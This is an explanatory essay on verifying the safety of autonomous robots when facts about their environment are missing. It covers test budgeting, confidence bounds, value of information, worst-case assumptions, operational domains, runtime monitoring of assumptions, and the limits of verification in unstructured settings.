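The calculation relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when only four or five of the 87 crossings fail. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe a standard and safer construction, which uses an exact interval for each unknown probability and divides the permitted error among the intervals. Suppose 83 of 87 crossings and 1,170 of 1,300 labels succeed. The exact lower limits are about 0.886 and 0.882, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together at 95%. Their product is 0.782, so the pass becomes inconclusive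 again. The method is cautious because multiplying the lower limits amounts to assuming that the robot was lucky in both series at once. An engineer who wants a pass by this stricter standard needs about twice the money. With £80,000, 166 successes in 175 crossings and 2,250 in 2,500 labels give a limit of 0.803.

The rule also requires the rates 0.95 and 0.90, which the trials are supposed to establish. A small pilot is usually run to estimate them, but a pilot of 20 crossings has a 36% chance of producing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would allocate all the remaining money to the labels. Adding one success and one failure to the count avoids this, because 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22.

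Assuming that the two conditions fail independently makes little difference here. If they fail in 5% and 10% of missions, at most 15% of missions fail, however the failures are related. The mission success rate is therefore at least 0.85, compared with 0.855 under independence. Without the assumption, the lower limit for the best split drops from 0.811 to 0.801.

### Sensitivity alone can pick the wrong place

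Later work accounts for the observations an engineer already has. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) considers a ground vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain and slips with a different unknown probability on each. The estimated trip length from the samples so far is 25.51 steps, while the true average is 21.62.

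Badings and colleagues calculate how much one more sample from each terrain would lower the upper limit on the vehicle's trip time. The reduction is 2.74 steps for terrain 1, 0.07 for terrain 4, and zero for terrain 3, which the route never crosses. The trip time is most sensitive to slipping on terrain 4, but another sample there would help less because the vehicle already has 60, compared with only 12 from terrain 1. In the example, terrain 1 also has the worst estimate, with a slipping probability of 0.50 instead of the true 0.25.

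In tests on a simulated grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 unknown quantities, always sampling where the limit would improve most approached the true value faster than spreading the samples evenly or sampling wherever the interval was widest.

### What changes for a robot

In the tele-assistance study, Alasmari and colleagues take the operational profile (the pattern of use, such as how often patients press the panic button) as known from earlier deployments, and treat only the reliability of the services as uncertain. For a robot in a new place, the reverse is often true. The maker may know how well the robot crosses wet concrete, while nobody knows how often the concrete is wet. The maker can pay £400 for another test crossing, but has to wait for the weather to learn how often the concrete is wet.

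Sensitivity analysis shows whether the missing profile matters. If the robot succeeds in 99% of crossings when the bay is dry and 95% when it is wet, an error of 0.1 in the share of wet days changes the overall success rate by only 0.004. If the robot succeeds in only half of its wet crossings, the same error changes the rate by 0.049. Improving the robot's performance in the wet may therefore be cheaper than keeping weather records for a year.

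Badings and colleagues assume that they can sample any quantity. VERACITY tests each component separately, which is easy for a web service that answers in milliseconds, but a robot's tyres can only be tested on a floor, and somebody has to take the robot to each terrain. Each visit has a fixed cost, so small rounds are expensive. Alasmari and colleagues found that rounds of 1,250 to 10,000 units had almost the same total testing cost, while rounds of 80,000 raised it by about 30%. For a robot, this suggests a few well-planned visits rather than many short ones or a single long one.

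Knowing what different places have in common can reduce the number of visits needed. Schnitzer and colleagues show how to combine observations that depend on the same hidden quantity. Their example is a Mars rover whose chance of getting a signal at each position depends, in a known way, on the reliability of two satellite channels, so a signal at one position provides information about all the others. In the simplest case, several probabilities are equal. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 30 braking trials in each of ten aisles and never falls short. If the engineer treats the aisles separately, she can conclude only that the failure rate in each is below about 16%, at 95% confidence overall. If the concrete is the same throughout, she can pool all 300 trials, and the limit drops to 1%. Pooling is not justified if the aisles differ, for example because the roof leaks over one of them.

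Records of whole missions are another easily obtained source of information. Gerasimou and Zhao's tool, EPIK, uses them to estimate unknown probabilities. In their example, the operators of the fruit-picking robot know the success rate and average duration of 200 past missions but never recorded the robot's energy use. If only the retry probability y is unknown, a success rate of 0.80 determines y, and the model then gives an average energy use of 2.755 units. EPIK's estimates came within 0.004 of the expected values, but Gerasimou and Zhao calculated those values from the same model, so the comparison tests only the algorithm.

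When x and y are both unknown, the success rate alone does not determine the energy used per fruit. A robot that rarely fails and never retries can have the same success rate as one that often fails and always retries, but the first uses 2.0 units of energy per fruit and the second uses 4.8. Adding the average duration provides a second equation, so both unknowns can be found.

When an event has never been recorded, the usual estimate of its rate is zero, which is not credible. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a simulated underwater vehicle that cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines and must not damage them. The paper extends conservative Bayesian inference and uses expert statements, such as 88% confidence that the damage rate is below about 10⁻⁸ and 10% confidence that it is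 between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The method then computes the range of estimates compatible with these statements and with the damage-free operation so far.

The remaining 2%, about which the experts said nothing, largely determines the upper end. After an operating time t without damage, the limit is roughly 0.008/t, so reaching 10⁻⁷ requires a t of about 80,000. A good argument for reducing the 2% would lower the limit much faster than more missions would.

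A single observation can also be decisive. Suppose a robot sometimes gets stuck in a doorway, and each attempt to free itself succeeds with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.01. If that probability is constant, the robot will eventually get out as long as it is positive, however small, but will stay stuck forever if it is zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distinction matters throughout the verification of models with interval probabilities. Ordinary methods of analysis suffice if no interval has a lower end of zero and a positive upper end. For requirements about what eventually happens, one reliable recording of an escape rules out zero, and can therefore be more useful than a thousand trials that only reduce the interval's upper end.

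### When to stop buying data

A narrower interval is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this principle, which they credit to Howard (1966), to software agents that act on stored information. If an agent has a sixty-day-old shipping address, confirming it before sending routine printed documents costs more than an occasional mistake. The agent should confirm the same address before shipping a valuable item because an error would cost more, even though the address is equally reliable.

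The same calculation applies to the delivery robot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it falls short of the requirement, and that leaving it in storage costs £100,000 in lost savings. A test costs £40,000 and is correct 95% of the time, whether or not the robot is adequate. The trials above would often be inconclusive, so they would be worth less. The value of the test, excluding its price, is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it.

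If deploying an inadequate robot would cost £1 million, deploying the robot without a test has an expected loss of £200,000, so it is better to leave it in storage and lose £100,000. With the test, the robot fails and stays in storage in 23% of cases, which contributes £23,000 to the expected loss. In another 1% of cases, an inadequate robot passes and goes into service, which adds £10,000. The test reduces the expected loss from £100,000 to £33,000, so it is worth £67,000.

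| Loss if an inadequate robot goes into service | Best choice without a test | Value of the test | Best choice when the test costs £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | Deploy | £0 | Deploy without testing |
| £200,000 | Deploy | £15,000 | Deploy without testing |
| £1 million | Do not deploy | £67,000 | Test, and deploy if the robot passes |
| £5 million | Do not deploy | £27,000 | Do not deploy, and do not test |

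In the first row the test is worthless because deployment would be the better choice even after a failed test. In the last row a pass would justify deployment, but the remaining risk cancels most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for an imperfect test. As the stakes rise, the best choice moves from acting without testing, to testing, to declining without testing, although testing is never the best choice if it is too expensive.

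The stopping rule is therefore to buy another batch of data only while the expected loss it avoids exceeds its price. Applying this rule to one batch at a time can end data collection too early. No number of crossings can show that the delivery robot passes if nobody has tested the labels, so a batch of crossings may look worthless on its own even when crossings and label tests together are well worth their price. Wang and colleagues address this by looking two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

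The order of the batches matters too. Both conditions have to hold, so the engineer should begin with the £4 trials. If only 300 of the first 400 labels are readable, the label rate is almost certainly below 0.80, which means the mission cannot meet its requirement. The engineer learns this for £1,600, before running any trials that require wetting the loading bay.

Sometimes a robot's expected performance is too close to the requirement for any reasonable budget to settle the verdict. With an expected mission rate of 0.855, the best split needs about £26,000 to bring the lower limit up to 0.80. The cost is inversely proportional to the square of the margin above 0.80, so at an expected rate of 0.81 it would be close to £780,000. Alasmari and colleagues warn that a verification may end without a result in such cases. The owner should not deploy such a robot as it is, even though it probably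 meets the requirement. Improving it is likely to be a better use of the money, since doubling the margin cuts the data needed to about a quarter.

All of this depends on the 20% and the sums in the first column, neither of which comes from the test. The calculation also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. An owner who saves £100,000 by deploying an untested robot may be passing the risk to the people who work in its path, and the owner may not trade a legal safety requirement against savings. Where one applies, value of information can still show which tests to buy and when to give up, but it cannot justify deploying without them.

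## Proceeding when the information is missing

When a fact is unavailable or costs more to obtain than it is worth, the owner can sometimes still use the robot. The engineer can assume the worst value, keep the robot away from places where the fact matters, predict what other people will do from what they want instead of recording their behavior, or let the robot gather the fact while it works. Each option reduces the data needed but still requires some facts.

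### Assuming the worst

Suppose nobody has measured the grip in a new building, and the engineer puts b = 1 m/s² into the stopping rule instead of 4. At 2 m/s the robot still covers 0.4 m before the brakes act, but then needs 2 m to stop, so the total rises from 0.9 m to 2.4 m. If the layout leaves only 0.9 m, the robot has to slow to about 1.16 m/s, the speed at which vT + v²/(2b) equals 0.9 m when T = 0.2 s and b = 1 m/s².

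| Assumed braking b | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Top speed with 0.9 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.9 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.4 m | 1.54 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 2.4 m | 1.16 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.4 m | 0.85 m/s |
| 0.1 m/s² | 20.4 m | 0.40 m/s |

Assuming the worst case slows the robot on every trip. At 1.16 m/s a route takes 73% longer, so a robot that drives eight hours a day loses about 3.4 hours' worth of work each day. The 299 test stops that might support a better figure take about ten hours at two minutes each. Assuming the worst case is therefore reasonable for a robot that will stay a day or two, but a poor choice if it will stay a year.

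Assuming several worst cases together can increase the required distance by more than the sum of their separate increases. For passive safety, the example robot needs 1.78 m if b is 4 m/s² and obstacles move at up to 1 m/s. Lowering b to 1 m/s² adds about 3.5 m, and raising the obstacles' speed to 2 m/s adds 0.75 m. Doing both adds about 5.9 m, because the robot takes longer to stop and the obstacle approaches faster throughout that time. Having to stay 7.6 m away from everyone would make the robot impractical in a shop.

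A worst-case bound also needs evidence. Assuming that the robot can brake at 1 m/s² or more requires a coefficient of friction of at least about 0.1, and oil or wet ice can provide less. Only a braking rate of b = 0 needs no evidence, but then the stopping distance is infinite and the proof covers only a stationary robot. A loose bound is easier to support than a tight one, because the engineer can soap the slickest floor in the building and test there instead of mapping every aisle. She still has to find that floor, though, and may miss a condition that nobody listed.

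Some quantities have no single worst value. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, describes a car's speed display, which multiplies the wheel speed by the circumference of the tyre. The tyre deforms with temperature and road conditions, so the circumference for the car in her study can be anything from 2,118 to 2,293 mm. The display must never show less than the true speed, so the cautious choice is to calculate with the largest circumference. But if the tyre actually has the smallest circumference, the display shows about 130 km/h when the car is travelling at 120 km/h.

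A 1975 European directive permitted an excess of 10% plus 4 km/h, or 16 km/h at 120 km/h, so the worst-case assumption was good enough. The 2017 protocol of the car-rating programme Euro NCAP permits only 5 km/h, which the worst case can exceed at speeds above roughly 60 km/h. Precise measuring equipment would solve the problem, but Aniculăesei notes that it is too expensive for production cars. The function she studied estimates the circumference during the drive, using satellite positioning and the wheel sensors.

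### Staying where the facts are known

The engineer can also keep the robot off the wet floor instead of measuring it. The operational design domain then covers only dry sealed concrete, and the engineer no longer needs most facts about wet concrete.

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators normally begin by approving a system for only a few combinations of use and context. They would revise these combinations as evidence arrives, much as drug regulators first approve a medicine for limited uses. Testing would start in the laboratory, then move to real surroundings under close control, where engineers put the system into difficult situations to find its limits. Supervised service would follow, and a system could also move back a stage. Bakirtzis and colleagues concede that regulators cannot simply copy the procedures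 for drugs.

Their example is a delivery drone that may fly only while it has a network connection and must land on the spot if the connection drops. A ground robot delivers parcels in the same area, and the hazard is that the drone lands on it. The drone seldom loses the signal in a suburb, but concrete buildings in a city weaken the signal and make the hazard more likely. The designer could study how the ground robot moves around the city, or could have the drone land only in prescribed zones on roofs. With roof landings, the designer doesn't need to know where the ground robot goes, but the drone can deliver only where there is a suitable roof.

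A narrower domain reduces the time a robot can operate, and errors in detecting the domain's boundary reduce it further. Suppose a warehouse floor is wet for 10% of working hours, and a moisture sensor is meant to keep the robot parked during them. The sensor misses 2% of wet hours and reports 5% of dry hours as wet. The robot is then idle for 14.3% of working hours, almost a third of them because of false alarms, and drives outside its domain for 0.2%.

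The engineer now has to establish how reliably the sensor detects wet floors instead of how the robot brakes on them. Under the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that the sensor misses at most 2% of wet floors takes 149 independent readings without a miss. This is probably a good trade, because holding a sensor over a damp patch is quicker and safer than making a robot skid on one.

Leaving the domain mid-task is harder to handle. If a sprinkler starts while the robot is travelling at 2 m/s, the robot has to stop on wet concrete, where the b from the dry tests does not apply. A sensor that recognises water more than 0.9 m ahead would help with a puddle but not with a sprinkler. The engineer therefore still needs a cautious lower bound on b for the wet floor, even if the robot uses it only for one last stop. The drone has the same problem, because its domain includes only places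 with a connection, but the dangerous landing happens after it loses the connection.

### Reasoning from what others want

An engineer who lacks records of how people behave can sometimes use their goals instead. A worst-case model of a forklift driver includes one who parks across the aisle forever. Recordings of real drivers could show how rare that is, but they cost money. *Pareto-Rational Verification* assumes the other party's goals are known and excludes behaviour that defeats them.

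The engineer writes down the system's behaviour, the requirement it must meet, and a list of goals for its environment. The system's behaviour is fixed first, and each possible response of the environment then achieves some of the goals and misses others. A response is Pareto-optimal if no other response achieves all the same goals and at least one more. The system passes if it meets its requirement under every Pareto-optimal response.

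Suppose a forklift driver meets the robot at a crossing and has two goals, never to stop and never to collide. If the robot always gives way, the driver can achieve both. By colliding, the driver would miss at least one goal and gain nothing, so the verification excludes collisions and the robot passes. If the robot never gives way, the driver must either stop or collide. Each response achieves one goal and misses the other, so both count as rational, and the robot fails.

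The method does not rank goals, so the second verdict may look too harsh. Nearly every driver would rather stop than crash. The engineer could correct this by deleting "never to stop" from the list, but then the driver's only rational response is to stop. A robot that never gives way would pass the test, leaving the driver responsible for avoiding the collision. The verdict depends on the list of goals, so somebody has to find out what the driver's goals are.

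The paper's example is a self-driving car that must eventually cross an intersection without an accident. Its environment is two other cars and the system that controls the traffic lights. Their goals include turning every light green at some point, letting cars cross without accidents and getting several cars across at once. In a worst-case model, the light could stay red forever, so no car could meet its requirement.

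The method combines the other cars and the lights into one agent, which makes the calculation easier. With t goals there are at most 2ᵗ combinations of achieved and missed goals, so three goals give at most 8 and ten give at most 1,024. *Pareto-Rational Verification* shows that computing effort need grow steeply only with the number of goals and, for some kinds of requirement, the complexity of the formulas. In practice there are likely to be few goals. A related approach treats each party separately and assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For requirements written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, that problem is in a much harder complexity class.

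Combining everyone into one agent assumes that outcomes are Pareto-optimal for the group, not just that each person is sensible. Two drivers who both act reasonably can still block each other in a narrow aisle, even though both would have got through if one had waited. The verification leaves this outcome out because it is not Pareto-optimal for the pair.

The guarantee applies only if people pursue the listed goals sensibly. The proof doesn't cover a tired driver who runs into a stationary robot, because he gains nothing by doing so. A teenager in a shop may have a goal that nobody listed, such as finding out what the robot does when someone jumps in front of it. To learn how often such things happen, the engineer would need the behavioural data that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

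The assumption that people act rationally therefore seems better suited to proving progress than to proving safety. The engineer can prove that the robot avoids collisions with anyone who stays within certain limits of speed and braking, whatever their goals, and assume sensible behaviour only to prove that the robot eventually gets across. If someone behaves foolishly but stays within those limits, the robot may be delayed but will still avoid a collision.

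As another shortcut, Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest requiring the drone to cope with random movements by a ground robot that the designer can neither control nor model in detail. This too takes no behavioural data. But a robot moving at random seldom heads for one particular spot, while a real delivery robot might go to the same door every morning.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Some facts become available only once the robot is at work. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. It can also check the requirement itself, but a monitor that detects collisions does so too late to prevent them. A monitor can detect earlier that a person is moving faster than the proof assumes.

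In a thesis written at Clausthal University of Technology, Aniculăesei describes a procedure for monitoring assumptions about a system's surroundings. During the safety analysis, engineers write each assumption as a formula and attach it to the requirement that depends on it. They then derive a monitor from the formula and test it by deliberately breaking the assumption. If the design assumes that obstacles move at no more than 2 units of speed, the testers let them move at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and check that the monitor raises an alarm. The same monitor then runs in the real building.

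Aniculăesei tried this with a transport robot in one aisle of a hospital ward in Stuttgart. Project staff played the nurses and visitors, partly to avoid insurance problems and partly to keep out of the real nurses' way. The design assumed that people moved at no more than 0.2 (presumably metres per second). In nine test cases of ten runs each, she varied how fast people actually moved and the range of the robot's sensors.

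The robot met its safety requirement when everyone kept to the limit. When people moved at up to 0.25 or 0.3, it sometimes violated the requirement in seven of the eight cases, and seemed to do so less often when they exceeded the limit by less. There were no violations in the eighth case, where people moved at up to 0.3 but the sensors had the longest range of the trial, 1.6 m. A longer range did not help in every comparison. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%, so the trial is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

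If the speeds are in metres per second, 0.2 is also a small fraction of walking pace, and any ordinary visitor would have set off the alarm. A monitor helps only if the assumption usually holds, because if a robot raises the alarm at every passer-by, either it rarely moves or its operators learn to ignore the alarms.

Aniculăesei's monitor compares the assumed limit with the highest speed it has recorded, so one running visitor in the morning leaves the alarm on for the rest of the operation. This is correct for recording whether the assumption was true, but an engineer would use current speeds to decide when the robot should slow down and when it may speed up again.

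### Warning time and a safe fallback

An alarm is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. In the simple version of the stopping example, with people approaching at up to 1 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 1.6 m. If someone instead runs towards it at 3 m/s and the monitor takes 0.3 s to measure that speed, the two come 1.5 m closer in that time. The robot then travels 0.9 m in the 0.7 s it needs to stop, while the runner covers 2.1 m. The sensors must therefore detect the runner at least 4.5 m away, nearly three times the range the original proof required.

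Even then, the monitor works only for people who run at up to 3 m/s. It replaces a tight assumption that is often false with a looser one that is rarely false, but requires a longer sensor range. The advantage over assuming 3 m/s all the time is that the robot slows down only when somebody is running.

The robot also needs a safe fallback after the alarm, one that does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Hard braking is a sensible response to a fast pedestrian, but not to a slippery floor. Aniculăesei leaves the reaction to an alarm outside the scope of her thesis and forbids the monitor to change the system's behaviour, because the design-stage proof would no longer describe what the machine does. If the robot is to slow down or stop after an alarm, the engineer has to include that reaction in the model and prove it safe under weaker assumptions.

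Some assumptions show measurable signs before they fail. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change continuously. A formula in this language can have a numerical value, called robustness, as well as being true or false. Robustness measures how far the formula is from being violated. One of their examples is a robot that has to stay within range of a wifi router. If the range is 20 m and the robot is 17 m away, the margin is 3 m. An engineer could set an alarm to go off while the margin is still larger than the robot's stopping distance.

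A robot rarely gets such notice about friction. It learns how slippery a floor is only by braking on it, and it should not do so for the first time in an emergency. It can instead enter an unfamiliar aisle at 1.16 m/s, which is safe if b is at least 1 m/s². While the way is clear, it brakes as hard as possible, then speeds up to 2 m/s if the measured deceleration is high enough. It has to brake hard because braking at 1 m/s² would show only that the floor provides at least that much. But a stop from 1.16 m/s at 4 m/s² covers just 17 cm of floor, so the higher speed depends on the further assumption that the rest of the aisle is similar.

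### Deciding when to look

A robot can also obtain a missing fact when it needs it. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints*, build this into formal synthesis, in which software generates a controller from a requirement instead of checking one that someone has already written. Tumova and colleagues remark that many synthesis methods assume perfect models of the robot and its surroundings, which do not exist in practice. If the robot can observe only part of its surroundings, the computation needed to produce a controller that is always correct grows exponentially with the number of possible situations.

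Fu and Topcu avoid most of this effort. They compute a controller as if the robot could observe everything, and have the robot fill the gaps as it goes along:

1. The robot keeps a list of all situations compatible with its observations so far, which the paper calls its belief.
2. For each situation on the list, the controller recommends an action.
3. If every recommended action is harmless in every listed situation, meaning that the controller can still complete the task afterwards, the robot picks one of them at random.
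4. Otherwise it queries its sensors. Each query settles whether some statement is true and so removes situations from the list. The robot continues until the recommendations are harmless or no sensor can shorten the list any further.

Suppose one of two aisles is blocked and the robot doesn't know which. The controller recommends the right aisle if the left one is blocked, and the left if the right one is. If the robot can back out of a blocked aisle, it tries either one, since a wrong guess only wastes time. It uses its camera first only if it cannot back out, because a wrong guess would then be irreversible and end the mission.

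Fu and Topcu prove that with a sufficient set of sensors the robot completes its task with probability 1, though the proof does not establish how long this will take. The proof also assumes that every query returns the correct answer and that the robot can make several queries before anything around it moves. The method therefore suits conditions that stay the same for a while, such as a blocked aisle, but not the position of a walking pedestrian.

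Monitors involve a similar choice, because readings use power and bandwidth. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, start from a flaw in standard monitors, which treat a fact missing from the record as false. Their case study is a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. Under one rule, the rover may abandon the mission only if there is gamma radiation. If it turns back and the record contains no gamma signal, a standard monitor reports a violation, even though the sensor may be broken. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a camera with a dirty lens detects no cuts in a barrel, the monitor treats the barrel as intact.

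Ferrando and Malvone give each fact separate entries for "true" and "false", so an unknown fact has neither. They also introduce a "rational" monitor, which can change what it observes while it runs. A monitor that can take only a few readings can use the rule it is checking to decide when to take them. For example, the rule about turning back holds at any level of radiation while the rover continues its mission, so for this rule the monitor needs the gamma reading only when the rover turns back.

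The warehouse robot can reduce the information it needs in the same way. At 2 m/s with more than 2.4 m clear ahead, it can stop even if its braking deceleration b is only 1 m/s². A more accurate value of b for the floor matters only when the gap is shorter.

### Returning the records to the developers

Observations from operation can also improve the next version of the system. In *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, another Clausthal thesis, Mauritz (2019) addresses the problem that there are too many traffic situations to cover affordably with road tests. He moves much of the testing into simulation and uses monitoring on the road to find what the simulations missed.

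One of his monitors checks whether the car's behaviour meets the requirements. A second compares the current traffic situation with those that engineers have already tested in simulation. If the situation is untested, the car can take a safety measure, and the recording goes back to the developers, who turn it into new test cases. The comparison also helps check the monitoring, because if the car passed a test of a situation in simulation but behaves incorrectly in it on the road, the simplified description of the situation is probably faulty.

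Mauritz applied this to a lane-change assistant and recordings from German motorways. To keep the list manageable, Mauritz had the monitor store only a simplified description of each situation. It recorded other cars' speeds relative to the test car but not their absolute speeds, and it left out road curvature. The simulator needed absolute speeds, so Mauritz had to choose plausible values by hand. Engineers who want to reuse operating data have to decide beforehand what to record. Weather, for instance, can be included in the new tests only if the monitor has recorded it.

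Mauritz acknowledges that the monitor cannot detect objects missing from the specification, so the new tests leave them out too. He also notes that everyday situations fill the records quickly, while critical ones, from which developers would learn most, take a great many miles to turn up. A large fleet of prototypes would find them sooner but would use up much of the money that simulation was supposed to save. He suggests choosing test routes where rare situations occur more often.

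Developers can join rare fragments from different recordings into new scenarios, but someone has to check the results for realism because they may contain movements that no real car would make. If developers move quality assurance into operation, the car will encounter many situations for the first time among other road users, so its fallback has to be ready before the first drive, even if the data are still incomplete.

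### Facts that expire

Even a well-measured fact does not stay true forever. Tyres wear, a new cleaning product leaves a film on the concrete, and a busier shift brings faster forklifts. Aniculăesei points out that an assumption can prove false in service either because it was wrong from the start or because the surroundings have changed.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that something alters the grip of the warehouse floor. After a year, the chance that the test results no longer describe the floor is 21.5%, far more than the 5% risk that the original sample was misleading. Repeating the tests every three months keeps the chance of outdated results below 6%, but costs four times as much as testing once a year. It also makes sense to repeat the tests after a known change, such as new tyres or a new floor coating.

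Data from normal operation can keep a fact up to date without special tests, but only if enough data arrive before the fact changes. A robot that makes ten informative stops a day needs 30 days to collect the 299 that support a 1% limit on failures. If the condition of the floor changes every week, only the last 70 stops describe its current condition, and they support a limit of 4.2% at best. A single robot could work there for years without collecting enough current data to support the 1% limit. Ten robots of the same kind would collect enough in three days.

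Loose bounds stay valid longer than tight ones. If a new cleaning product lowers the actual braking deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s², a proof that assumes 4 no longer applies, but one that assumes 1 still does. An owner who accepted a lower operating speed in order to use a loose bound therefore saves some money on renewal.

Shared data also become outdated. Lincoln Laboratory's radar records date from 2007 and 2008 and have become less representative as drones have spread. The OpenSky Network still collects new broadcasts, but someone has to rebuild the encounter models from them.

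DevOps, in which the same organisation develops, releases and monitors its software in a continuous cycle, could support this upkeep. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, reviewed its use in automated driving, where developers need to react quickly to incidents. The cycle can update facts about the road, but every release may make facts about the car out of date. If an update changes the image-recognition software, the rate of missed obstacles was measured on the old version, and the reaction time T may have changed as well.

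### Which choice suits which fact

An engineer will usually handle different missing facts in different ways. For the warehouse robot, the engineer might assume a low value of b on the first pass down an aisle, keep the robot out of the loading bay when the bay is wet, assume that drivers act sensibly only to show that the robot gets through a crossing, and have the robot monitor how fast people walk.

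| Choice | What it saves | What it costs instead | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Precise measurement, and some of the renewal | Speed or space on every trip, plus evidence for the loose bound | Short stays, and facts that hardly affect the result |
| Narrow the domain | Most facts about the excluded conditions | Lost use, a way to detect the boundary and a safe way to stop beyond it | Excluded conditions are rare and easy to recognise |
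| Assume that others pursue their goals sensibly | Records of how people behave | A correct list of goals, and no guarantee if people are careless or malicious | Showing that the robot makes progress, with safety proved separately |
| Collect during operation | Part of the data collection before release | Sensors with enough range, a verified fallback and staff to review the records | Facts that change often, if the robot can detect the change in time to reach a safe state |

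## Why unstructured environments limit what can be verified

An engineer can assume the worst case for an operating condition, monitor it, or keep the robot away from places where it matters, but only after someone has identified the condition. In a warehouse, the engineer can identify nearly all the relevant conditions, and obtaining information about them is mostly a matter of money. In a forest, a shop or a busy street, some of this information is unavailable before the robot starts work, whatever the budget.

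The two kinds of fact differ in whether ten times the money would produce them in time. It would pay for more crossings of the loading bay when it is wet, or more hours of radar records. It would not reveal what film next year's cleaning product will leave on the concrete, or how shoppers will treat the robot once they are used to it. Experience from elsewhere can make a few more of these facts obtainable. If a similar robot has worked in another shop for two years, its owner may have records of how customers' behaviour changed, although the customers were different people.

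### Conditions nobody has listed

Device drivers were easier to verify partly because, as Seshia and colleagues point out, the interface between a driver and its surroundings is well defined. A model that allows the known calls in any order covers nearly everything that can happen. A forest floor has no such interface. An engineer who knows little about the terrain can let friction, load and slope take any value, but the model will still leave out a wire wrapping around an axle, because allowing every value helps only with variables the model already includes.

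Leahy and colleagues call it "inherently impossible" to model unknown aspects of a system's surroundings, so designers have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. They consider the problem most serious when the system operates somewhere other than where its designers intended, when its surroundings change over time, or when the system itself changes them.

Engineers can't model a condition they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how incomplete their list is. Suppose staff record 2,000 unexpected stops by a robot and sort them into 60 kinds by cause, 18 of which occurred only once. Each of those 18 stops would have had a new cause if it had come last, so about 18 in 2,000, or 0.9%, of future stops should have a cause not yet on the list. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. At 20 stops a day, a new cause would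 turn up every five or six days.

The estimate does not show what the new causes will be or whether they will be dangerous. It also needs records from operation and assumes that the place stays much the same. Still, it helps the engineer decide whether a list of causes is nearly complete. If only one of the 60 kinds had occurred exactly once, the engineer could expect a new cause about every 100 days.

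Random sampling also gives some protection against conditions nobody anticipated, because test stops drawn at random from normal operation include the effects of whatever was on the floor. A proof lacks this protection because its assumptions include only the conditions somebody wrote down.

Even when a robot's measurements disagree with the model, the reason may be unclear. Suppose a monitor finds that the warehouse robot is slowing at 3 m/s² instead of the modelled 4. The robot may be on a wet patch outside its operational design domain, in which case the proof will apply again once it returns to dry concrete. Or the modelled figure may be wrong even for dry concrete, and then the proof doesn't hold anywhere in the building. Leahy and colleagues want methods that distinguish these cases, and they consider existing monitors and tests for unfamiliar data unsuited to the purpose. They add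 that recognising an unanticipated situation requires some model of what nobody anticipated.

### Places that change and people who react

Safety standards for critical systems forbid changes to a product. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) gives the example of aircraft, whose certification covers even the microprocessors, so manufacturers buy and store enough of them for an estimated 50 years of production. Manufacturers can't hold weather, traffic or the habits of pedestrians constant in this way. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, therefore describes assurance as ongoing and dependent on context.

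Repeating the measurements helps if a place changes slowly and for reasons unrelated to the robot. Changes that the robot itself causes are harder to prepare for. A robot that drives over the same stretch of forest path 40 times a day can turn firm ground into mud, and even an accurate survey done before the robot arrives would not show this.

People also change their behaviour. Suppose that in a robot's first weeks in a shop, somebody steps into its path on one trip in 200, and the robot fails to stop in time on one in 10,000 of those trips. That is one failure in 2 million trips. Once regular customers come to expect the robot to stop, somebody steps into its path on one trip in 20. The failure rate rises to one in 200,000 trips, although the robot brakes as well as before.

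Seshia and colleagues review several ways to model people. An engineer can assume they might do anything, assign probabilities to their actions, or infer their goals from recordings. The last method, inverse reinforcement learning, depends on the quality of the recordings and on which features of the scene the designer chose to include. Seshia's group has built models of drivers from experiments with volunteers in driving simulators. These models describe how people drive among the vehicles in the experiment, but people may drive differently once a tenth of the traffic is driverless.

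Other machines raise a similar problem. Suppose two manufacturers each prove that their robot gets through a crossing safely if other vehicles give way to it. Forklift drivers do give way, so both robots pass their trials. When the two robots meet, neither gives way, so the assumption behind each proof is false, and no amount of data about forklift drivers would have revealed this.

Past frequencies of operating conditions are almost useless for predicting future ones when an adversary can cause those conditions deliberately. A thief who wants the parcel inside a delivery robot will try different tricks until one stops the robot, and he can then repeat the trick that worked. A condition that arose once in a million ordinary trips may then arise every time the robot passes his door.

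### What should the camera report?

An engineer may be unable to write the assumption for a camera at all, whereas for braking she at least knows what to measure. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and in what language. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists this as an open problem in 2026 and suggests new languages that could describe how the objects in a scene relate to each other.

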